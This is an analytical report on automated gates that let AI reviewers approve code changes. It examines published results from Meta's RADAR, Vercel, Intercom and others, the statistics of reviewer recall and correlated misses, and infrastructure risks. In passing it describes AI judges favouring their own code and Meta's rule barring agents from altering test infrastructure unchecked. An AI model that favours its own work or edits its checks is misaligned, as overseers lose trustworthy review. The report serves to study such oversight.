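1. Record who wrote each change when it is submitted: the agent, the model version and the person who assigned the task. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this later. At the true share of agent commits, only a third of those that Horikawa and colleagues' best classifier flagged were really an agent's.
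2. Freeze the score and run it on later changes. Report recall at the proposed threshold, and the failure rate below it, separately for human-written changes and for each agent.
3. Check the ranking within the AI-written changes alone. If faulty ones don't score higher than sound ones, the model needs retraining on AI-written changes, and no adjustment to the scale will help.
4. If the ranking holds but the level is off, recalibrate each group separately with Platt scaling.
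5. Afterwards, watch the share of each agent's changes that pass the gate. A jump in one week, with no change in the work, suggests that the agent has changed.

Splitting the results into AI-written and human-written changes matters because errors can cancel out. Suppose a score gives each of 4,000 changes, half of them AI-written, a 4% chance of needing a bug fix. If 160 changes need one, the score matches the overall rate exactly. But if 110 of those 160 were AI-written, the actual rates were 5.5% for AI-written changes and 2.5% for human-written ones.

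Model versions are harder to validate because there's so little time to collect data. If a new version produces 600 changes with no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 changes without a failure, plus 30 days for failures to appear, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Bug fixes and planted faults provide evidence sooner than incidents do. Until there is enough evidence, the cautious course is to keep the new version's changes in shadow mode, with a person still reviewing them.

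Retraining on more history may not be enough. In Horikawa and colleagues' study, it raised the detection AUC for Claude Code from 0.705 to 0.752 but had no clear effect for Copilot.

### How many faults an AI reviewer finds

Most gates include an AI reviewer to catch faults that a score can't. Its recall is the share of faults it finds, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are right. Poor precision wastes developers' time, but a gate that treats a lack of warnings as approval needs high recall to keep faults out.

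In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how many of 174 known defects in open-source Python projects AI reviewers could find. They had each reviewer examine the pull requests that introduced the defects, then used three language models to judge whether any comment identified the defect. The best systems found about 33%. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, even though the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. Usefulness is the study's closest measure to precision, but it also counts sound suggestions about style.

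The two best systems did better on severe defects, finding 46% and 49% of them. They ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, so newer models would probably score higher. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests AI reviewers over several rounds of comments and revisions, found consistently low recall, and most models did markedly worse on TypeScript and C#.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not gate merges. They may be right, but low recall on this benchmark isn't enough to show it. Every pull request in the benchmark had merged, so whoever reviewed it had missed the defect or let it through, and the human detection rate is close to zero by construction. Finding a third of these defects is a strong argument for adding an AI reviewer to human review, but little evidence of how the two compare on ordinary faults.

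An AI reviewer improves a gate only if it stops more faults than the people it replaces. In the earlier example of 10,000 low-score changes, 10 incidents got past human reviewers. If those reviewers stop half of all faults, there were 20 faulty changes. An AI reviewer that stops a third of them lets about 13 through, three more than before. If the human reviewers stop only one fault in five, there were 12.5 faulty changes, and the same AI reviewer lets about eight through, two fewer than before.

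This calculation counts the benefit of AI review twice if an AI reviewer was already commenting on these changes while people reviewed them, as one did on most pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. In that case, the 10 incidents got past both the AI and the people, so the company can't count the benefit of AI review again when it removes the people.

Approval by such a reviewer is also weak evidence that any single change is sound. If 20 of 10,000 changes are faulty, the average risk is 0.2%. If the AI reviewer stops a third of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, the average risk among the changes it approves is still about 0.15%.

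### Evidence from AI reviewers in use

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is close to the best benchmark result, but this may be a coincidence.

Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at the estimate. Anthropic's review agents draw on a memory of past incidents, so they may have had hints about the bugs they were looking for unless the relevant entries were removed before the test. The estimate also comes without a false alarm rate. Like the benchmark, it covers only bugs that had got past the checks in place at the time, so it supports the claim that automated review adds something but can't show that automated review catches what people used to catch.

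Clinton also reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic began requiring its agents to write a proof that each finding was valid. That requirement is worth copying because it gives developers a way to check a warning. But as with human reviewers, the number of comments doesn't measure the share of defects caught.

An AI reviewer that only comments may not save people any work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests than expected from the comparison group, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people rose in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while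 those from bots kept rising. With a Copilot review, human pull requests merged slightly faster and bot pull requests more slowly.

Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase. Most of the bots were simple rule-based programs, and AI agents submitted only 1.7% of pull requests. Xu and colleagues didn't measure faults. Their result is a warning about the business case, because a person still made every merge decision in these projects and faster feedback seems to have attracted more submissions.

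### When reviewers miss the same faults

No single check catches every fault, so gates combine several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 faults the first missed, so four get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new and all 20 get past both.

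Most pairs fall in between. For two reviewers who each miss a share *m* of faults, with a correlation *ρ* between their misses:

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Twelve of every 100 faults get past both reviewers, three times as many as if the reviewers' misses were independent.

Some correlation seems likely, because subtle faults are hard for everyone and models learn from much of the same public code. A reviewer built on the model that wrote the change may also share the blind spot that produced the fault. In one of Patel and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to reorder two steps in a library. The obvious solution reads a sequence of values twice, but some Python sequences can be read only once, so the second reading finds nothing. All eleven models, from several developers, got the task wrong, although the repair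 is one line.

Evidence from outside code review points the same way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may get worse as AI reviewers improve.

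Song also ran an experiment on 30 AI-written documents and code modules containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the items found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study is also weak evidence for code because it has one author, two-thirds of the items were tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song couldn't verify some of the records for the original model. It still suggests that a company choosing a second reviewer should give more weight to the model's ability than to who developed it.

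Clinton says that Anthropic's review agents, each with a narrow task, don't share biases and blind spots. Separate instructions probably help, because an agent looking only for permission errors is less likely to miss one. But Clinton gives no data, and agents that run on the same model could still share that model's gaps in knowledge.

### Models judging their own code

Besides having blind spots, a model may also rate its own work too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this self-bias statistically and found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. Some weaker models showed almost no bias, or rated their own answers too low. The models tested are now old, and the study isn't specifically about code.

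*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many such measurements confuse bias with quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. With code, tests can provide an independent check. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures a model's bias as the share of programs it judges correct minus the share that pass their tests. If a reviewer approves 90 of 100 programs written by its own model and 80 pass, its bias is +0.10. If it also approves 90 of 100 human programs and 80 pass, it is equally lenient towards both. A reviewer with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out.

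Patel and colleagues tested agents that review and repair their own finished patches. In each cell, the first figure is for the agent alone and the second is for the agent with self-review.

| Model | Completed the task and avoided the later defect | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% → 35.9% | 77.8% → 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% → 24.1% | 84.4% → 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% → 18.4% | 59.9% → 57.1% |

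Contrary to the paper's introduction, these results show that review tools did help. Self-review found some hidden defects, but it also broke work that had been correct. When told what the defect was, five of the models fixed it about 91% of the time. They could repair these defects but mostly failed to detect them, so a reviewer that catches different defects is more useful than another pass by the same one.

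A company can measure this overlap with the faults it plants to test its human reviewers. It runs every check in the gate on the same 100 faulty changes, including some that an agent wrote, and counts the faults that every check misses. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20, the second misses 20, and both miss 14. The second reviewer has then caught six of the faults the first one missed, but would be expected to catch 16 if their misses were independent. The company should count the risk score as one of the checks, since a tidy change with a confident description may get past the score and the AI reviewer for the same reason.

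## Judging the results that companies report

Several companies have combined these checks, used the result to approve real changes and published what happened. Most of their figures compare changes that were approved automatically with changes that weren't. But someone deciding whether to drop human review needs to compare low-risk changes that a person reviewed with similar changes that nobody reviewed.

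### How a diff gets through RADAR

Meta's RADAR is the largest of these deployments. Adams and colleagues describe a gate that first sorts each diff by its source, because different sources have to meet different conditions. One source is codemods, which are programs that make the same kind of edit in many files. Another is runbooks, which are prompts that engineers prepare for RACER, Meta's coding agent. Each runbook covers one type of task, such as removing dead code.

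| Source of the diff | What Meta checks about the source | Diff Risk Score (DRS) threshold | AI reviewer | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Engineers approve the transformation once | None | No | None |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Engineers approve its configuration | P20 | Yes | None |
| RACER runbook | Its record over the past 60 days | P50 if on an approved list, otherwise P20 | Yes | 10 to 2,000 diffs |
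| Person | Role, time at the company and on-call duty | P5 | Yes | None |

These are typical settings, and each organization within Meta can choose its own thresholds. People face the strictest limit, P5, under which only the least risky 5% of diffs qualify.

A runbook qualifies only if, in the past 60 days, it landed a minimum number of diffs, caused no production incidents, and had few reverts and few rejections by people. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code. It also excludes any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name, so that an agent can't change the test infrastructure without a person checking.

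A diff from a codemod with fixed rules needs neither a low DRS score nor the AI reviewer's approval. Every other diff that meets the conditions for its source must pass the gate's rules on excluded code, meet the DRS threshold and be approved by the AI reviewer with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A diff that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

Meta sorts diffs by who submits them, which isn't always who wrote them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people use AI for diffs that Meta classes as human-authored. If a developer had an agent write the checkout change and then submitted it themselves, the change would probably go through the route for human-authored diffs, so the results for "bot" diffs don't cover all AI-written changes.

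### What Meta's figures count

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The diffs it landed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the production incident rate. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but Adams and colleagues state that they aren't causal estimates, because Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random.

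RADAR's revert and incident rates are per diff reviewed, including the 38% that didn't land through RADAR. A diff that never lands can't be reverted or cause an incident, so counting it lowers both rates. If none of that 38% landed by another route, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be about one half of the rate for other diffs, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. If people later approved some of the 38%, RADAR's figures include diffs that had human review. The paper doesn't specify whether the rates for other diffs are per submitted diff or per landed diff, so a reader can't correct the ratios exactly.

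The paper gives only ratios, not the number of incidents. In Meta's 2023 test data for DRS, about one diff in 590 caused an incident. If other diffs still cause incidents at that rate, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among RADAR's 535,290 diffs.

The figures also don't break the diffs down by source. RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week at the time of the study. At that pace, it would have needed more than two years to land all 331,720, so most of them probably came from codemods or people. If codemods with fixed rules made a large share of them, the low incident rate partly reflects mechanical edits that neither the risk score nor the AI reviewer checked.

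Many of the diffs may also have been recent. RADAR's throughput reached 25,000 reviewed diffs a day, and at that rate it would reach the total in three weeks. The paper gives no dates or follow-up period, so some incidents may not have appeared yet.

Adams and colleagues also report that Meta relaxed a DRS threshold from P25 to P50 "without degrading safety". Their evidence is the same pair of ratios for all 535,290 diffs, which combines diffs from before and after the change and so could hide a later rise in failures. A company that relaxes its threshold should compare the failure rate of the newly admitted diffs, here those between P25 and P50, with the rate below P25.

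The paper reports that RADAR reduced median time to close by "over 330%", which is impossible because no duration can fall by more than 100%. Perhaps diffs that people reviewed took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 70% or 77%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare RADAR's diffs with the ones people reviewed, so part of the difference comes from RADAR getting the easier changes.

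### How much of the gap selection can explain

A good risk score produces a large gap in incident rates even when people review every diff. In the 2024 test of DRS by Abreu and colleagues, the riskier half of diffs contained 88.5% of the incidents and the safer half contained 11.5%. The incident rate in the safer half was therefore about one eighth of the rate in the riskier half (11.5 ÷ 88.5), although people had reviewed the diffs in both. Meta could have labelled the safer half "approved by RADAR", changed nothing else, and truthfully reported that RADAR's diffs caused about one eighth as many incidents.

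One fiftieth is about a sixth of one eighth, and RADAR's other filters could plausibly account for the difference. The AI reviewer accepts formatting, comments, documentation and dead code removal, and some of those edits are very unlikely to break a running service. The track record rule excludes bots that have caused trouble, and the fixed rules exclude sensitive code. DRS itself may also have improved. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents, which would make the incident rate among unflagged diffs about one fourteenth of the rate among flagged ones.

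The gate also makes the comparison group look worse. In the earlier example, 10,000 changes had 20 incidents, a rate of 0.2%. If a gate takes over the safer half, the other 5,000 changes contain 17.7 of those incidents, a rate of 0.35%. The rate for "other changes" rises by three quarters even though the code is the same.

Selection explains why the incident rate can be so low, but it doesn't show that reviewing these diffs would have been useless. Suppose reviewers would have stopped four in five of the faults that RADAR let through. With review, RADAR's diffs would have had 1/250 of the incident rate of other diffs, so removing review multiplied their incidents by five. Meta would report a ratio of 1/50 whether this were true or reviewers would have stopped none of the faults.

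This is why a footnote in the paper matters more than the headline ratio. The footnote is awkwardly worded, but it apparently means that domain experts examined every incident from RADAR's diffs and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That judgment directly estimates *r*, the fraction of faulty changes that reviewers stop, for the changes the gate approves. If there were about 18 incidents and the experts were right about all of them, *r* could still be as high as about one in six, because the sample is small. Even at that rate, review would prevent only about three of every 18 such incidents.

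It is harder to decide how far to trust the experts. People who know that a change caused an incident usually find the fault obvious, which should have made the experts more likely to conclude that a reviewer would have caught it. But the paper doesn't report how they made their judgements or whether they had a stake in RADAR's success. A better check would be to put the same diffs, unlabelled, into the queues of reviewers who don't know about the incidents. This would still cover only changes that caused incidents, not smaller bugs or poor design.

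The revert ratio is much less favorable to DRS than the incident ratio, perhaps because Meta trained DRS to predict incidents and engineers revert changes for many other reasons. Some of those reverts are precautionary, but others may undo changes that a reviewer would have called unnecessary.

### Vercel's 671 unreviewed pull requests

Vercel's trial, published in April 2026, compared low-risk changes with other low-risk changes. It covered one repository, which holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week. Before the trial, people approved more than half of its pull requests with no comments and 18% in under five minutes.

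Google's Gemini, a language model, read each pull request's title, description and edits and labelled it HIGH or LOW risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure were supposed to be HIGH. A person had to approve every HIGH change, as well as any change that touched 100 or more files or a path with designated owners. The model labelled 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, and the rest LOW. Some of those LOW changes would still have gone to a person because they touched a path with designated owners.

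LOW pull requests could merge without human review, though engineers could still ask for one. Engineers reverted none of the 671 that merged without review and two (0.39%) of the other 513, which had a voluntary review. Vercel concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

A result of zero still leaves a range of possible revert rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 pull requests is (1 − *p*)⁶⁷¹. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% interval, when *p* is 0.55%. Vercel used a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, whose upper end after *n* changes with no failures is:

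1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 674.84 = 0.57%

The company rounds this to 0.6% and correctly says that the rate is below the 1% limit it had set. So the trial supports the claim that fewer than 1% of such pull requests are reverted when nobody reviews them.

The claim that review makes no difference is much harder to support. The same method gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the reviewed group's revert rate. If dropping review doubled the true rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, 671 unreviewed changes would still produce no reverts about 7% of the time. The results also don't show that unreviewed changes did better. If review had no effect and two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 pull requests, both would be in the reviewed group 19% of the time.

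To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39% to 0.78%, the company would need about 6,000 pull requests in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0039 × 0.9961 + 0.0078 × 0.9922) / 0.0039² ≈ 6,000

That is 12,000 pull requests in total, which the repository would take about 30 weeks to receive even if every one were low-risk. The trial had about a tenth as many.

The two groups also differed from the start, because engineers decided whether to have a change reviewed, and a careful engineer is more likely to ask when unsure. The reviewed changes may therefore have been riskier, and their reviewers may have stopped several faults while letting two through. That would hide a real benefit of review. In addition, 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so the trial partly compares no review with very light review.

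Vercel set limits in advance for ending the experiment, which is good practice, but one of them was loose. The company would have stopped if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its baseline of 1.7%. Reviewed LOW changes had a revert rate of only 0.39%, so the rate for unreviewed LOW changes could have been 13 times as high without reaching the limit. A limit for a gate should be based on the past failure rate of the changes the gate will approve.

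According to the title, 58% of pull requests in the repository merge without human review. In the trial, however, 57% of LOW pull requests did so (671 of 1,184), and that figure excludes HIGH ones. The 58% may refer to a later period or to LOW changes only.

### The incident that a person approved

One rollback during Vercel's trial followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change HIGH risk, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel says the classifier caught the dangerous change but the human let it through.

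The case shows that sending a change to a person doesn't make it safe. But the HIGH label only meant that the change needed human approval, and Vercel doesn't report that the classifier found the fault. A classifier that labelled every change HIGH would have given this one the same label. To compare the classifier with the reviewers, a reader would need to know how many faulty HIGH changes the reviewers stopped, and a count of rollbacks doesn't include faults stopped before merging.

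The better argument for the gate is its effect on the changes people still read. Pull requests per reviewer fell from 13 a week to just over five. For large HIGH changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of HIGH reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If some of those concerns were real faults that reviewers would otherwise have missed, a gate could reduce failures overall even if it let a few more through in LOW changes.

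These are before-and-after figures, though, and the classifier had begun posting warnings on HIGH changes, which may have prompted people to mention security. The share of HIGH changes that people rubber-stamped fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%, so extra time doesn't seem to have changed the habits of the least careful reviewers.

Rollbacks of all kinds fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. A weekly count is useful because extra harmless changes can't lower it. But if the trial lasted four weeks, there were about eight rollbacks, compared with about eleven at the earlier rate, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

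### Other companies with zero failures

Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software, reports a similar result. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes more than 500 AI-approved pull requests over three months with no production incidents. The AI approves over 60% of all pull requests, and the median merge time for those fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Intercom, a customer service software company, began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had no reverts.

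| Company | Changes the AI approved | Failure counted | Failures | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (pilot) | About 100 | Revert | 0 | 3.7% |
| Customer.io | About 500 | Production incident | 0 | 0.8% |
| Vercel | 671 | Revert | 0 | 0.6% |

The last column uses the Wilson formula. Customer.io's result isn't necessarily the strongest, even though incidents are more serious than reverts, because incidents are also much rarer. At Meta's 2023 rate of one incident per 590 diffs, 500 randomly picked diffs would cause no incidents about 43% of the time, even without a gate to select the safe ones.

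Companies are also more likely to publish their results when they have had no incidents. Suppose ten companies each let a gate approve 500 changes, and on average one change in 500 causes an incident. About four of the ten will have no incidents and can truthfully report that. If the other six wait to publish, readers will see only the four reports of zero incidents.

The same arithmetic applies to Meta's rule that a runbook must have no incidents in 60 days. A runbook whose diffs cause incidents at the average rate would still have a clean record after 100 landed diffs 84% of the time. The rule is good at removing runbooks that fail often, but it takes about 1,800 diffs without an incident to rule out an average incident rate. Meta doesn't give the minimum number of diffs it requires.

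Bates also describes a fault that the AI reviewer caught. A developer needed to send three facts about each user to an outside service, and used an existing data object that also contained the user's name and email address. The code passed its tests, but the service would have stored this personal data. This is a convincing example of what an AI reviewer can do that a risk score can't. But a company's collection of catches doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody has counted the faults the AI missed.

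### Intercom's tenfold gap

Over 19% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases merge with automatic approval, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. The review agent divides the work among several other agents. For instance, one checks whether the edits match the description, and another follows how the change affects the rest of the program. The review agent does not approve large pull requests, which gives engineers a reason to submit smaller ones.

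The most striking figures are Intercom's revert rates, which the company presents as evidence about AI-written code that its automated pipeline approved. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones in server code. In code that runs in the user's browser, they reverted 0.22% and 2.00%, respectively.

However, the company splits its revert figures by who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents drove over 93% of the company's pull requests, while the AI approved only about 19% of the total. Even if agents wrote every automatically approved change, the AI approved only about a fifth of agent pull requests (19.2 ÷ 93). If the revert figures cover the same period, people approved most of the changes behind the 0.53% figure, and the gap would look much the same if the AI had never approved anything.

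The gap between agents' and people's results isn't good evidence that agents write safer code, either. When agents write 93% of changes, the few that people still write may be unusual, urgent, or ones an agent has already failed to complete. Comparing agents and people on similar tasks could show whether the gap comes from who wrote the code or from the kind of task.

The relevant group is the smaller set of 497 pull requests that went from an AI author to production with only AI review in the first four weeks of the wider rollout. Intercom doesn't give a separate revert count for them, but it says it doesn't expect the rate "to hold at zero forever", which suggests that none may have been reverted. If so, the upper limit on their underlying revert rate is about 0.8%, which is higher than the revert rate for AI-written changes as a whole.

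Intercom also reports that downtime caused by faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Downtime is a direct measure of harm, and the drop is reassuring about the company's engineering as a whole. But automatic approval may not explain it, because it covers less than a fifth of pull requests, and testing, monitoring and the size of changes may all have shifted in those nine months. Intercom adds that most of its largest outages had nothing to do with changes to product code, so neither automated nor human review would have prevented them.

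### Approval at PyTorch, GitHub and OpenAI

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, has adapted Meta's approach for public code. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR that would approve a maintainer's changes only if the maintainer could already approve changes to those files. The stated aim was to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. By November, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that the resulting system, GreenLight, was letting an AI reviewer approve maintainers' pull requests.

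GreenLight removes only the second reader of a change. The first reader is an expert who could have approved the same change for a colleague. In May, PyTorch didn't accept unreviewed AI-written code in its main repository, and the usual norm was that people should read every line an agent had written for them. The May announcement says that RADAR's approvals at Meta "are good" but gives no failure rates.

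GitHub's setting for Copilot approvals lets a company adopt AI approval without building anything. Administrators can limit these approvals to chosen file paths with a fixed rule, so a team could allow them for documentation and exclude the payments directory. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's. GitHub's announcement contains no data on how often approved changes fail, so a team that turns the setting on has to collect its own.

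Anthropic began offering something similar in November. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that the company's Claude Ship agents launched in beta. Razzaq (2026) writes in *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* that they can review, fix and approve pull requests on GitHub. A buyer should ask whether the agent that approves a fix catches different faults from the agent that writes it.

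In December 2025, OpenAI said that its coding agent, Codex, reviews every internal pull request, but this doesn't mean that people have stopped reviewing. In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that AI systems produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, and that this code needs checking because it may be wrong.

One OpenAI team stopped requiring human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote about a million lines of code for a new product in five months. Three engineers, later seven, oversaw roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. People could still review them, but agents did almost all of the reviewing. The team let changes merge with few blocking checks because it found that mistakes were easy to correct and that waiting held up too much work.

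That reasoning suits a product in internal testing with a few hundred users, most of them colleagues, but it suits a payment system poorly because some errors there are hard to correct. Lopopolo gives no revert or incident rates, but says the team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor AI-written code, work that those rates wouldn't measure. Agents now do much of this cleanup through small automatic repairs. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design of such a codebase will remain over several years.

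### A trial that would settle the question

The randomized trial described earlier, which assigns reviewers at random to some of the changes that pass the gate, would settle the question. The company should write down which outcome it will measure before the trial starts, because a company that chooses afterwards can pick whichever measure favours the gate. For example, it might count any change that, within 60 days, causes an incident, is reverted for a fault, or requires a bug fix that engineers trace back to it.

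A company should also decide how large an increase in failures it would accept. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small trial will usually miss a real difference. Suppose 4% of reviewed changes fail and the company would accept an increase of up to one percentage point. If review has no effect, a trial with about 6,000 changes in each group has an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. If 240 of the reviewed changes and 252 of the unreviewed ones fail, the estimated increase is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.9. The upper end is below one point, so the gate passes. With a tenth as many changes and the same failure rates, the interval would reach about +2.5 points and the gate would fail, even though the difference would not be statistically significant.

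Authors will sometimes ask for a review of a change that was randomly assigned to the unreviewed group. The company should allow the review but still count the change in that group. Moving it would bring back the problem in Vercel's trial, where authors sorted the changes themselves. If many authors ask for reviews, the groups become too similar. If 43% of the unreviewed group got a review anyway, a real increase of one point would look like about 0.6, and detecting it would take three times as many changes. These reviews would also make the gate look safer than it is, so the company should report how many took place.

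The people who trace failures to particular changes shouldn't know which changes were reviewed, because an engineer who sees that nobody read a change may be quicker to blame it. The reviewed group should get the company's ordinary review, since that is what the company is deciding whether to drop. If the company plants faults and its reviewers catch very few, a good result for the gate doesn't mean that careful review would be useless too.

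Incidents are too rare to be the trial's main outcome, even at Meta. If RADAR's diffs cause about 18 incidents per 535,290, testing whether review would halve that rate would take about 1.4 million diffs in each group, and people would have to read all the diffs in the reviewed group. Incidents work better as a reason to stop the trial early. A company could pause it after any incident above a set cost, or once failures in the unreviewed group exceed those in the reviewed group by a number chosen in advance.

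Assigning individual changes at random can't measure the benefit of giving reviewers more time for risky code, because the same reviewers handle the remaining changes from both groups. To measure that, the company has to randomly assign whole teams, with some using the gate for three months while others wait, and then compare all of their failures, including those from high-risk changes. A company with ten teams will get only a rough answer. Several companies could get a better one by pooling their results, using the same eligibility rules and definition of failure.

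## Scoring infrastructure and configuration changes

Most published results from risk gates concern application code. Vercel sends every infrastructure change to a person, and Meta left configuration diffs out of a trial on code reviewers. A company that wants its gate to approve infrastructure or configuration changes has little direct evidence and several reasons to expect worse results than with application code.

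Infrastructure as code means describing servers, databases, networks and access rights in text files, which a tool uses to create the real resources. Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, keeps a record, called the state, of what it has already created. It compares the files with the state and produces a plan, which lists the actions that would make the real resources match the files. Applying the plan carries out those actions. A configuration change alters a setting that running programs read, such as a timeout or a list of blocked addresses, often without a new release.

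Scoring application code relies on the assumptions that small edits usually have small effects, that tests run in something like the real environment, and that a revert restores what was there before. All three regularly fail for infrastructure. One line in a shared network file can cut off every service on the network. Test environments tend to have fewer machines, looser permissions and no customer data. Reverting a change restores the text of a file but not any database records the change deleted.

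Agents now write many infrastructure changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total. About 72% of the agent pull requests could be identified only by traces in the commits, such as a co-author line, so a gate that recognizes agents by their bot accounts would miss most of them.

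### A one-line edit that deletes a database

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in an AWS database that Terraform manages, and a security scanner reports that the database isn't encrypted. An agent opens a pull request that changes one line:

```
  resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
-   storage_encrypted = false
+   storage_encrypted = true
```

This looks like an improvement. But AWS can't switch on encryption for an existing database of this type, so Terraform has to destroy the database and create a new one. The plan makes this clear:

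```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database is empty. If the company has left deletion protection off and set Terraform to skip the final backup, the orders are lost, and the automatic backups may be lost too.

This change would look safe on nearly every feature that Kamei and colleagues used. It adds one line and deletes one, and its entropy is zero because it touches a single file. Few people edit a database definition, and they rarely do so, so the file's history also suggests low risk. Meta's features might do better, because they include whether a file belongs to a critical service. A language model might have learned that this setting forces a replacement, but the diff doesn't show whether the database already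 exists or holds anything. Vercel's classifier defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. For this edit the evidence is in the plan, so Vercel's blanket rule for infrastructure is a sensible precaution.

Tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. Terraform replaces the small database in the test environment within minutes, and the tests pass because they load their own sample orders. Reverting the change would lose more data. Changing `true` back to `false` also forces a replacement, so Terraform would delete the second database, including every order placed since the first deletion, and create a third.

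Anyone who reads the plan can see the danger. A program can detect it too, because the machine-readable version of the plan lists the actions "delete" and "create" for this resource. An engineer who noticed the danger would copy the data into an encrypted database and move the shop over to it before deleting the old one.

A Terraform plan is only as accurate as the state it is computed from. If Terraform can't find its state, the plan lists every resource as new and shows no deletions. The state can also change between approval and application. The gate should therefore compute the plan from the real production state, save that plan, and allow only the saved plan to run.

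### What the score should read

| Question | Where to find the answer | Example that should go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change destroy anything that holds data? | The actions and resource types in the plan | Deleting or replacing a database, disk, storage bucket or encryption key |
| Does it widen anyone's access? | Access policies and firewall rules before and after | A role that can now reach every resource, or a port open to the internet |
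| How many systems does it affect? | A map of which services depend on which resources | An edit to a shared network, the login service or domain names |
| Can the company undo it? | Deletion protection, the date of the last successful test restore, and the plan that a revert would produce | A change whose revert would also destroy something |

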